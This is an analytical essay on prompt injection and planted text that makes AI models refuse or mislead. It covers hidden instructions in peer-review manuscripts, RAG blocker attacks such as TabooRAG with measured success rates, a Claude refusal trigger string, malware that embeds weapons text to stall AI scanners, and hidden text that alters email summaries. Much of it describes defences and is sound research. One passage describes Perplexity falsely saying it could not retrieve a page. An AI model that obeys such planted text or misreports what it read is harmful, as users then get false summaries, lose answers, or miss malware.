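The largest experiment on scripted refusals concerns scientific peer review. Conferences and journals send manuscripts to reviewers, some of whom paste the file into a chatbot and submit what it writes. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found preprints from 14 institutions with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Conference organizers can also hide text in manuscripts to make a reviewer's chatbot refuse to write the review or leave a mark in it.

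Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) studied both uses in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. The preprint describes 5,600 experiments on papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, all published before November 2022, before capable chatbots became widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones.

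A larger version appeared in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. As Search Engine Journal describes it, the researchers used 100 papers, five families of payload, three positions in the document and five repeated runs, and collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. Those factors alone give 100 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 15,000, so some families presumably contained several payloads. (Fourteen payloads in total would give exactly 42,000.)

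Orders to refuse, to write a positive review, and to send the reviewer to an outside web address each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. Opening the address would alert the organizers. The mark, made of Cyrillic letters that look the same as Latin ones, worked in 94.27% of cases on ChatGPT and 88.17% on Gemini. Assodigitale's *Università di Torino*, an Italian news report, gives similar figures, with success rates of up to 99% for manipulated reviews.

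The mark succeeded less often than the refusal, which is surprising because the mark only adds to the reply, while the refusal replaces it. The likely reason is that a model has to swap individual letters correctly to produce the mark, which is harder than declining. The lower rate may therefore reflect the models' abilities rather than resistance to the instruction.

The refusal result is also far from IH-Benchmark's 66.6% average resistance for task integrity. One difference is that a reviewer uploads the manuscript, so the model may receive it as part of the user's message rather than as a tool output. Another is that the instruction is believable, because many publishers forbid AI reviews and a manuscript that tells an AI not to review it may well reflect a real policy. Hardly anyone has a good reason to forbid a summary of someone else's mailbox. The products and models also differ.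 Search Engine Journal concludes that the weakness is inherent in how these models process text and that nobody can patch it. This seems too strong, since two Claude models resisted every planted instruction in IH-Benchmark, although those tests cover tool outputs and not uploaded manuscripts.

### Should conferences use them?

At least two large conferences have hidden instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, and both told the model to leave a mark in the review rather than refuse to write it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a machine-learning conference, did this. Some ICML reviewers had agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to understand a paper and polish a review. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling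 a model to use both in its review. The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, 2025).

The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so accidental matches are very unlikely. A human-written review that happened to contain five of the phrases would include ten pairs, so its chance of matching the paper's pair would be about one in 1.4 billion. The organizers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review by someone under the ban. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

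The organizers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for the submission had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the violations found are probably only the most careless cases. The method was publicly known for most of the review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the chatbot's output.

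A scripted refusal stops the review at once, so a reviewer who has forgotten the rule gets a reminder and nobody loses a paper. But a determined reviewer can copy the visible text into a new file and try again without the organizers knowing. The refusal also comes too late to keep the manuscript confidential, because the reviewer has already uploaded it. This matters at NeurIPS, which bans such uploads because they breach confidentiality. At ICML, a refusal would have affected every reviewer who opened the file with a chatbot, including those with permission to do so. The organizers could ignore a mark in reviews by people who had broken no rule.

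The main objections apply to both methods. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He also ran into a practical problem while reviewing for NeurIPS, when converting a PDF to a Word document made the hidden text visible. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The NeurIPS committee tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalize the paper, but a reviewer who never asks may still penalize it. Sara Atito, another reviewer, doubts that hidden prompts will solve the larger problems of peer review.

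Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted reviews. The case for ICML's version is fairly strong, since its reviewers had chosen or accepted the ban and the organizers acted only against people who broke it. Auer's mistake is harder to excuse, because an author could have a paper rejected over text the conference inserted. Organizers could largely prevent this by telling all reviewers in advance that the conference may plant such text, though this would also warn the people they want to catch.

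Authors who plant instructions have a much weaker case. Some claimed that their hidden text was also a trap for lazy reviewers. Zhicheng Lin rejects this defense in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Lin argues that a real trap would tell an AI not to review the paper, which amounts to asking for a refusal. ICLR treats an author's request for a positive review as attempted collusion and also holds the reviewer responsible for submitting the resulting review.

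*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) makes an economic argument that even self-serving instructions can do some good. In its model, a moderate risk of detection means that only researchers with weak papers plant instructions. Finding one is then evidence that the paper is weak, and referees respond by doing some of their reviews by hand. Once AI reviews are reasonably accurate, this benefit disappears and strong detection is better.

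All of these uses also depend on chatbots that follow instructions from whoever wrote the document. A model that did not follow an author's instruction to praise the paper would probably not follow the conference's instruction to refuse either, since both are hidden text in the same PDF. Conferences could instead print their policy visibly on the first page. A reviewer could then learn about the ban from a model that treats the document as information, and a reviewer like Auer would have no reason to blame the authors.

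## Refusals provoked by planted content

A scripted refusal depends on the model obeying the person who wrote the script, but planted content can also cause a refusal without any instruction to refuse. Suppose the seventh email contains a passage about making a weapon and nothing addressed to an AI. The mail assistant has to read the passage to summarize the mailbox, and it may decline the whole request because the conversation now looks dangerous. This is called a provoked refusal, and it is real in the sense that the assistant's own safeguards produced it.

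Those safeguards include the model's training to decline some requests and, at many providers, a safety classifier, a separate filter that checks the model's input or output and can stop the reply. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes as ordinary text from replies that the classifier cuts off partway.

The instruction hierarchy gives little protection here, because the email contains no instruction for the model to disregard. The model treats the passage as information, as OpenAI and Anthropic both ask, and refuses because of that information. A model could therefore resist every planted instruction in IH-Benchmark and still be easily made to refuse by a passage like this.

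### Blocker documents

Much of the research on provoked refusals concerns RAG systems, whose document collections often include text from strangers. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack that uses "blocker documents". The attacker adds one document, such as a customer review, to the collection. When a user asks a particular question, the system fetches the five most similar documents, including the attacker's, and the model fails to answer even if the other four contain the answer. A business owner could use this to keep bad reviews from influencing an AI-generated summary.

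The researchers tried to make the system give one of three reasons for not answering: the documents contain too little information, an answer could encourage harm, or an answer would be false or misleading. They compared three ways of making the planted documents. The simplest was to write an order to ignore everything else and give the chosen refusal, which produces a scripted refusal. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a text that would lead to the refusal, usually without giving any order. In the third, a program started from meaningless text and repeatedly changed one token, keeping whichever version brought the system's reply closest to the refusal. This text neither orders a refusal nor describes a danger, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

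Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on existing safety measures tended to be easier to block. This did not surprise them, since the attack partly exploits a model's tendency to refuse unsafe questions. But they tested only a few models, all from 2023 and 2024, so the correlation cannot show whether caution or some other difference between the models made them easier to block.

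### Why explicit methods faded

MutedRAG, a method from 2025, makes more direct use of a model's safety training. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it and compares it with later attacks. Each planted document combines the user's question with a demand for something plainly harmful. If the model takes the demand as part of its task, it refuses. This depends on the model mistaking the demand for a request from someone entitled to make it, so a model that disregards demands in documents has nothing harmful to refuse.

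This probably explains why MutedRAG rarely worked with GPT-5.2. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine, it succeeded in 74.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B and 5.6% with GPT-5.2. The system fetched the planted document for 94.4% of the questions in the GPT-5.2 test, so retrieval was not the problem.

The results suggest a gap between one old model and the rest more than a steady decline. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and MutedRAG succeeded in at most 19.7% of cases on these questions with any of the other eight models. Size is unlikely to be the reason, because the rate was only 8.7% with Ministral-3-8B, which is about the same size as Llama-3-8B but more than a year newer. The optimized gibberish of Shafran and colleagues was also much less effective with GPT-5.2 (21.5%) than with Llama-3-8B (63.7%).

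An explicit order can still work if it comes with a believable reason. The WDoS method puts its order to refuse inside a safety warning about the user's specific question. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 87.7% of cases on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It succeeded in only 25.0% of cases on Natural Questions, but the system fetched the warning for only 36.1% of those questions. When GPT-5.2 received the warning, it failed to answer in about 69% of cases (25.0 / 36.1).

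That is much higher than one would expect from IH-Benchmark, where GPT 5.4 at medium effort resisted about 95% or more of scripted refusals. The setting probably explains much of the difference. The prompt in these tests told the model to answer from the documents and, if it found no answer there, to say that it didn't know. A warning about the documents is more relevant to that task than a stranger's order is to summarizing someone's mail.

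However, WDoS is easy to filter out. The researchers screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects injections, before the system indexed them. WDoS then succeeded in at most 10.2% of cases for any model and question set, and never with GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions or HotpotQA.

### TabooRAG

In March 2026, Li and colleagues introduced TabooRAG, an attack that contains no instructions for such a filter to detect. It is closer to deception than to injection in the usual sense. Its documents present the subject of an innocent question as dangerous or legally restricted, so that a cautious model concludes it should not answer.

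The attack has to get past both the retrieval system and the model. Let q be the user's question, K the original collection and b the planted document. The retriever R returns the k documents most relevant to q, and G is the reply the model writes from the returned set D. The attack succeeds if

b ∈ R(q, K ∪ {b}; k) and G(q, D) ∈ Y,

where Y is the set of refusals. In other words, the system must fetch the document and the model must then refuse. For GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions,

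Pr[success] = Pr[fetched] × Pr[refusal | fetched] = 82.4% × 92.6% = 76.3%.

The same calculation for MutedRAG gives 94.4% × 5.9% = 5.6%. TabooRAG's documents are fetched less often but are far more effective once the model reads them.

The attacker cannot query the target system or see which model it uses, so one language model writes candidate documents and the attacker tests them on another until that model refuses. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the test model. Li and colleagues expected the documents to work on other models because different developers train their models to refuse in much the same circumstances, a similarity they call alignment homogeneity.

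They sampled 200 questions from each of three collections. The table shows TabooRAG's success rates on nine models, with MutedRAG's on Natural Questions for comparison.

| Model | MutedRAG, Natural Questions | TabooRAG, Natural Questions | TabooRAG, MS MARCO | TabooRAG, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.8% | 61.6% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.7% | 69.6% | 50.3% | 62.4% |
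| Gemma-3-12B | 19.7% | 63.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 65.1% | 46.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1% | 63.2% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.2% | 69.3% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.5% | 81.2% | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

TabooRAG had the highest rate of any attack in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and question set, but WDoS beat it on HotpotQA for every model except GPT-5.2. The Prompt-Guard filter lowered TabooRAG's average only from 66.2% to 62.1%, and with the filter on, TabooRAG had the highest rate in all 27 combinations.

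GPT-5.2 classified 84.7% of the questions as far from any sensitive subject. When the researchers added every document known to contain the answer, TabooRAG still succeeded in 77.8% of cases with GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions, so it didn't work merely by pushing better documents out of the five that the model saw. In the same test, the success rate of an older attack that floods the results with five planted documents fell from 42.8% to 3.7%.

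The scoring is fairly reliable. Li and colleagues excluded questions that a model couldn't answer even without an attack. Including them would have inflated the results (to 87.0% for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions). They did count "I don't know" as a refusal, although it might only mean that the model found no answer. To check this, they removed the instruction that had suggested the phrase in 212 such cases, and the model then refused explicitly in 206 of them.

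The 94.5% figure for GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA needs more caution. Judging by the fractions in the results, GPT-5.2 could answer only about 65 of the 200 questions without an attack, so the sample is small. GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents, and a model's own idea of a dangerous subject may well be especially effective at making it refuse. When Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, the rate fell to 69.2%. On Natural Questions, the same change lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 76.3% to 60.2% but raised Gemma's from 63.8% to 77.4%. The average over the nine models hardly changed (68.3% and 65.7%). The table is therefore better evidence that the attack works across many models than that any particular model is especially vulnerable.

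### Do models share refusal criteria?

Documents that the researchers had tried only on Llama-3-8B succeeded in 83.3% of cases with GPT-5.2, a much newer model from another company. Li and colleagues also tested whether different models failed on the same questions. Let C be the number of the nine models that a document blocks, and let pₘ be the attack's success rate with model m. If the models failed independently, the variance of C would be

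Var(C) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p₉(1 − p₉).

The actual variance was about 3.2 times as large, because some documents blocked nearly every model and others blocked almost none. Results for other developers' models also predicted the results for one developer's model. Ranking questions by those other results placed a question where the attack succeeded above one where it failed about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

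This shows that the same documents work on many models, but it is weaker evidence about why they work. Some documents may be more convincing than others, and a convincing falsehood could mislead models with different rules about what to refuse. The researchers found that the words in the documents predicted the outcome poorly, so the models probably weren't all reacting to a few alarming terms. The documents could still differ in how believable they are.

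Li and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the internal states of five open models toward the state typical of harmful requests. This partly fills a gap left by Joad and colleagues, who had changed models' internal states directly without planting any text. In Llama-3-8B, MutedRAG and WDoS both moved the state close to or past the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. In the four newer models, these two attacks had a weaker effect and the state stayed closer to that for harmless requests, while TabooRAG still often moved it across the boundary.

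Yet WDoS succeeded in more than 97% of cases on HotpotQA with all four of those newer models. A model may therefore be able to produce a scripted refusal without being in the internal state that accompanies a real one. If so, scripted and provoked refusals differ in how the model produces them as well as in what the attacker writes.

Checking the refusal afterward doesn't help much either. In one defense, a second model checked whether the retrieved documents supported the refusal and rejected it if they did not. TabooRAG's rate with GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell only from 76.3% to 75.9%, because the planted document supplies a reason for refusing. A classifier trained to spot fake news did best on these questions, lowering the rate to 53.7%, but it hardly helped on MS MARCO.

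An attacker still has to write a separate document for each question, and so must guess what people will ask. This is a real obstacle in a large public collection, but it mostly disappears in the mail example. Users often ask for summaries, and the assistant fetches every recent email whatever its subject, so the retrieval half of the condition is met automatically. But nobody has tested TabooRAG in that setting, and leaving out one alarming email may be easier for a model than answering a question whose whole subject seems forbidden.

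### Anthropic's test string

For several months, anyone could stop Claude with a single line of text that contained no instructions or dangerous content. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began using classifiers that can interrupt a reply while the user is still receiving it. Developers had to test whether their software could handle a partial reply, and asking them to write a dangerous request to do so would have been awkward. A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's page therefore offered a test string that would always trigger the refusal. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares this string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check the programs are working.

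The string stopped Claude no matter who supplied it, including when Claude read it in a web page or a file. From January 2026, website owners used this to keep Claude away. One blogger, Aphyr, had been receiving a lot of AI-generated spam and added the string to every page of the site. When Aphyr then asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The change took time to work because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one.

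This had an advantage for site owners over robots.txt or a planted request to refuse, because both of those depend on the AI's cooperation. But a user who asked about a blog post in the middle of a long conversation could lose the use of the whole conversation, not just one summary. According to Anthropic's page, refusals continue until the developer removes or changes the part of the conversation that caused them. Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that if a program stores the conversation and sends it again with every request, a single copy of the string can block all later requests until someone clears it.

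In March 2026, clawtom, an AI agent built on Claude, published an account of such a case. Its scheduled runs included reading its Wikipedia talk page. Someone left the string there with a comment about testing a kill switch, and every run that fetched the page then ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which made it look as if the agent was misbehaving rather than being attacked. The people responsible for the agent stopped it from working on Wikipedia, but this did not solve the problem because earlier runs had left the string in its stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. To fix the problem, the operator cleared the old context, and the program now replaces the string before the model sees it.

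Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behavior by May 2026, so the string no longer stops a reply. By then, the developer page, titled *Streaming refusals*, no longer included the string. The patch removed a particularly reliable trigger, but classifiers can still interrupt a reply when they flag something in the conversation. As of November 2026, Anthropic still tells developers to reset the conversation after such a refusal.

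### Malware that tries to stop its own analysis

A refusal is especially useful to an attacker when the model's job is to catch attacks. Many software teams now have a language model read a suspicious package before they install it. Olejnik warned in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the test string could end an automated assessment before it had checked anything, and that ordinary text on dangerous subjects might do the same, but less predictably. In 2026, malware authors tried using such text.

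The early cases came from Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that infects packages on npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found 471 malicious files in one campaign. Some of the malware opened with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, containing fake system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket, which says this could make a poorly designed scanner refuse or reach a verdict before it gets to the malicious code. Conventional checks, such as searching for known patterns, still work.

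UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, later used a similar trick. It put a weapons-related request in a script aimed at a target in Ukraine. The security company ESET discovered the technique and named it GuardBreaker (Help Net Security, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, August 2026). ESET infers that the group expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. By October, Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, was using the term "AI-analysis evasion" for the whole class of techniques.

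Not all of these techniques provoke a refusal. In the same broad campaign as Socket's sample, another company found a prompt that told the model to report the package as clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a North Korea-linked program for Macs that contained 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full memory and similar faults. These were meant to make the AI abandon its analysis, but they would work only if the model believed them. Weapons-related text can provoke a refusal even if the model recognizes why it was planted.

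### JFrog's comparison

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) offers the best evidence that planted content can provoke refusals. Cohen's employer, the security company JFrog, gave one Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people use them: in chatbots, through a programming interface (API), inside a coding agent, and on a local computer.

Claude's replies were blocked in every setup that JFrog tried. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the file to the end and reported the planted text and the hidden code.

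Cohen concludes that the outcome depended almost entirely on whether a safety filter screened the analysis, not on how capable the model was. In the blocked cases, the model visibly began a correct analysis, pointing out the suspicious code and even the planted text, before the filter replaced everything with a refusal. The two results for Gemini support this conclusion, although the chatbot and the API might also use different versions or instructions.

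The conclusion may be slightly oversimplified, because ChatGPT presumably has its own filters. The important difference could be whether a filter reacted to this text, rather than whether one existed. JFrog also used only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as providers adjust their filters.

It is less clear whether the trick has ever worked on a real target. ESET reports an attempt but doesn't name any scanner that the attempt stopped. The known samples are also only those that somebody caught, so these reports would omit any that went undetected because an AI scanner refused to read them.

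### Does stricter refusal give attackers a switch?

Cohen argues that spending a year making a model more cautious may give attackers "a more reliable off switch". But Cohen also blames the scanners' design, since a refusal is dangerous only if the software treats it as a clean result. ESET likewise says a missing answer should lead to further checks.

For malware scanners, the second argument seems stronger. A refusal gives no information about whether the file is safe, so there is no good reason to report it as "nothing found". The planted text is also a warning sign, because a legitimate developer has little reason to open a package with material about weapons. If a refusal sends the file to a person or a conventional scanner, the attacker has drawn attention to it. The remaining drawback is the extra work, which could matter if someone submitted thousands of such files.

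The same reply does little for someone who wants a summary of their mail. There is no second scanner to do the job, so the user has no summary even if the mail company's software correctly records the request as incomplete. That missing answer is itself the harm, so how easily a refusal can be provoked matters a great deal here, and the first argument has more force.

Strictness in general is less clearly the cause. The correlation that Shafran and colleagues found suggests it is, and Li and colleagues suggest that stronger safety instructions can make TabooRAG more effective. In their test, however, a more safety-focused prompt did not reliably do so. TabooRAG's success rate rose for four of the nine models, including from 61.6% to 81.0% for Llama-3-8B, but fell for the other five. The average barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%.

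Whether a filter checks the input or only the reply may matter more than how strict it is. A summary that mentions an email about weapons doesn't explain how to build them, and a report that a file contains malicious code doesn't explain how to write it. A filter that checked only the reply would probably have let the analyses in JFrog's test through. But providers also have a reason to check the input. If filters ignored files and web pages, a user could put a dangerous request in a document and ask the model to carry it out, and the filter would have to recognize the danger from the answer alone.

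## What users are led to believe

When the mail assistant answers a request for a summary with "I can't help with that," the user can't tell from those words what caused the reply. The model may have judged the request harmful. A safety classifier may have stopped the model's reply, and the company's program then filled in a stock sentence. The company may have a rule against such requests. The mail server may be down, and the model may have described the fault badly. Or one of the emails may have contained an instruction to refuse.

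Other manipulations leave the user with other false beliefs:

| What the user reads | Innocent causes | What planted text may have done | False belief | What the user probably does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | The model's judgment, a classifier, an operator's rule, a badly described fault | Ordered a refusal or provoked one | My request is forbidden | Gives up or rewords the request |
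| "Your mailbox is unavailable" | A server fault, an expired login | Ordered a false failure report or imitated an error message | My mail is unavailable | Waits, logs in again or contacts support |
| "These results may be unreliable" | Some emails are forged or out of date | Ordered the warning | My mail is unreliable | Ignores genuine emails or checks each one |
| A normal-looking summary | The assistant did its job | Added, changed or removed something | My request was answered in full | Acts on the summary |

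The last column is mostly guesswork. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that a manipulated reply doesn't by itself show that users act on it.

There is better evidence that users believe a refused request is forbidden. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot refusals, the way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' judgments of what it should do, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. People apparently take a refusal as a sign that the request deserved one. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, participants felt insulted and surveilled when a chatbot treated them as a risk. Someone whose assistant declines because of instructions in a stranger's email could easily conclude that they are being treated as a risk too.

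### How many refusals are fake?

The rarer genuine refusals are, the more suspicious a refusal should look. As an example with invented figures, suppose the mail assistant reads a planted order to refuse in 0.1% of requests and obeys it 30% of the time, and that it genuinely refuses 0.2% of the other requests. Out of a million requests, 1,000 would involve planted text, and 300 of those would end in a fake refusal. About 2,000 of the others would end in a genuine one, so fakes would make up 300 / 2,300, or about 13%, of all refusals.

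In general, if p is the share of requests with planted text, c is how often the model obeys it, and g is the rate of genuine refusals among the rest,

share of refusals that are fake = pc / (pc + g(1 − pc)).

The share changes a great deal with the inputs, which are again invented:

| Requests with planted text (p) | Obeyed (c) | Genuine refusals (g) | Refusals that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.2% | 13% |
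| 0.01% | 30% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.02% | 60% |

As long as both kinds of refusal are rare, the odds that a given refusal is fake are roughly pc / g. Cutting genuine refusals to a tenth therefore raises these odds as much as planting ten times as much text. A company that trains its model to refuse fewer harmless requests helps its users, but each remaining refusal is then more likely to be fake unless the model also obeys fewer planted instructions.

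On the open web the true share is probably far below 13%. The scan mentioned at the start found about one injection per 100,000 addresses, and the models that Khodayari and Acharya tested followed 3.9% of real injections in plain text. If every request read one random page, every injection was an instruction to refuse, and genuine refusals stayed at 0.2%, about one refusal in 5,000 would be fake. The share would be lower because most injections are instructions to do something else, but it could also be higher because an agent may read dozens of pages for one request.

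An average is also a poor guide to any one user's experience. The user with the planted instruction in their seventh email encounters it every time they ask for a summary, so p is 100% for those requests. With the other figures unchanged, more than 99% of the refusals they get are fake, while most users never see a fake refusal. A user can't observe p or c, but may notice that the request is harmless and that the same request worked yesterday. Both facts make a genuine refusal less likely.

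### Replies that carried the deception

A manipulated reply can add false information without withholding anything. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems. The attacker sends an email with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background. When the recipient clicks to have Gemini summarize the email, Gemini adds a false security warning to the summary. In the demonstration, the warning said that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

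This was an additive instruction, and the warning it produced was more convincing because it appeared in Google's own summary, where a user would expect any security notice to come from Google. The email looked harmless and needed no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because the attack can go out as bulk spam but works only on people who ask for a summary. Figueroa gives no success rate. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google told reporters that it had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack and was strengthening its defenses.

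A false warning gives the user something to question, but an altered summary can look normal. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an example from a test at the security company Forcepoint. Hidden text in an email about an invoice gave a different amount and date and told the model not to mention the change. All ten summaries of the altered email reported the false amount, which was more than five times the real one, and none included the real deadline or the contact's name. All ten summaries of the clean email got these details right.

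Gibney deliberately built the summarizer without any protection. It also ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so the ten runs are closer to one run repeated than to ten independent trials. The result shows how complete such a deception can be, but it doesn't measure how often one would succeed. A reader who opened the email would have seen the right amount, but many people ask for a summary to avoid opening the email.

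In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tried something similar on a system with tools and got the opposite result. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about garbage collection that listed an annual subscription at £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them hidden from human visitors. One was to say the service was free, and the others were to take actions such as emailing configuration files to an outsider. The text extractor dropped the parts of the page containing two of the instructions. The other four, including the one about the price, reached the model as ordinary text.

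Saxton asked about the collections from a phone, in a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could write files and send email. In all three runs, the model gave the price as £52, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and took none of the requested actions. These replies are close to ideal because the user gets the right price and learns that somebody has tampered with the page. But Saxton tested only one page in three runs, all on Saxton's own system, and warns that the next page will be worded differently.

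Consumer assistants gave more varied results in Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a test from June 2026. The testers made a page about an invented pair of earbuds, with a hidden instruction to call them the best available and add a code. They pasted the page's address into each assistant, and the server's log showed that nine fetched it. Mistral's assistant added the praise and the code to an otherwise fairly critical summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the injection. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and ERNIE ignored the instruction without mentioning it.

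The ninth, Perplexity, said it couldn't retrieve the page, although the log showed that it had, and its suggested follow-up questions repeated claims from the page. The same thing happened on a second run. Nobody had told it to report a failure, so a false failure report doesn't prove that planted text caused it. Two of the three assistants that never fetched the page answered anyway. Meta AI wrote a buying guide, and Microsoft Copilot recommended a different, real product. Their users would have thought the answers were based on the page.

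Companies already try to influence replies in this way. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a visitor clicks the button, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source and recommend it later. These prompts arrive through a link rather than a tool output, but they are also meant to make the user mistake a company's promotion for the assistant's own opinion.

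### Do people notice?

No published experiment seems to have asked people to tell a planted refusal from a real one. In the closest study of manipulated agents, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or writing a medical report. Each person did three of nine tasks, and in every task the researchers had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or did. Afterward, participants answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

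Before the tasks, about 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. Among those who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something or were unsure, and 2.7% could describe what had happened. People with technical expertise did no better than others (6.8% against 9.6%). Participants rated the medical task the most serious, but even there only 7.3% noticed that hidden text in a questionnaire had inflated a patient's depression score.

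Stronger warnings helped somewhat. 20.0% of people noticed something when a reminder appeared next to every reply, and 25.0% did when an alert interrupted their work. The gain depended on how easily people could check the result. In one task, a planted web page contained instructions for the agent to switch off its search tool and make up citations, so that the answer looked well researched. The alert raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. In the mail task, where the agent leaked private information and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

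These comparisons need some caution. The paper gives the three group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Every task contained an attack, so it is unknown how many people would report something odd about an honest agent. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which assumes a system that can already recognize the manipulation. People who missed the attack also often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

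Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a subtler kind of manipulation. They secretly marked a fifth of the e-books in a catalog as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose one using either a search page or a chatbot. They measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, counting it as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

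| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but its rate was still nearly double the search page's. Most people failed to name the sponsored books because they noticed no bias, though those who did notice it usually named the right ones. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar in exchange for the book, the share of people who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

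The order in that experiment came from the chatbot's operator rather than from a stranger's text, but the user has the same evidence in both cases. If anything, a book recommendation should be harder to judge than a mail summary, because users can check the summary against their inbox but have no correct answer to compare the recommendation with.

A summary can affect people even if they don't believe every word of it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages, varying the presence, position and slant of an AI summary, and found that the summaries influenced what people thought about the issues.

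The evidence on refusals comes from real refusals rather than fake ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, false answers and, in four of the five groups, refusals over 18 exchanges. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. They also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did.

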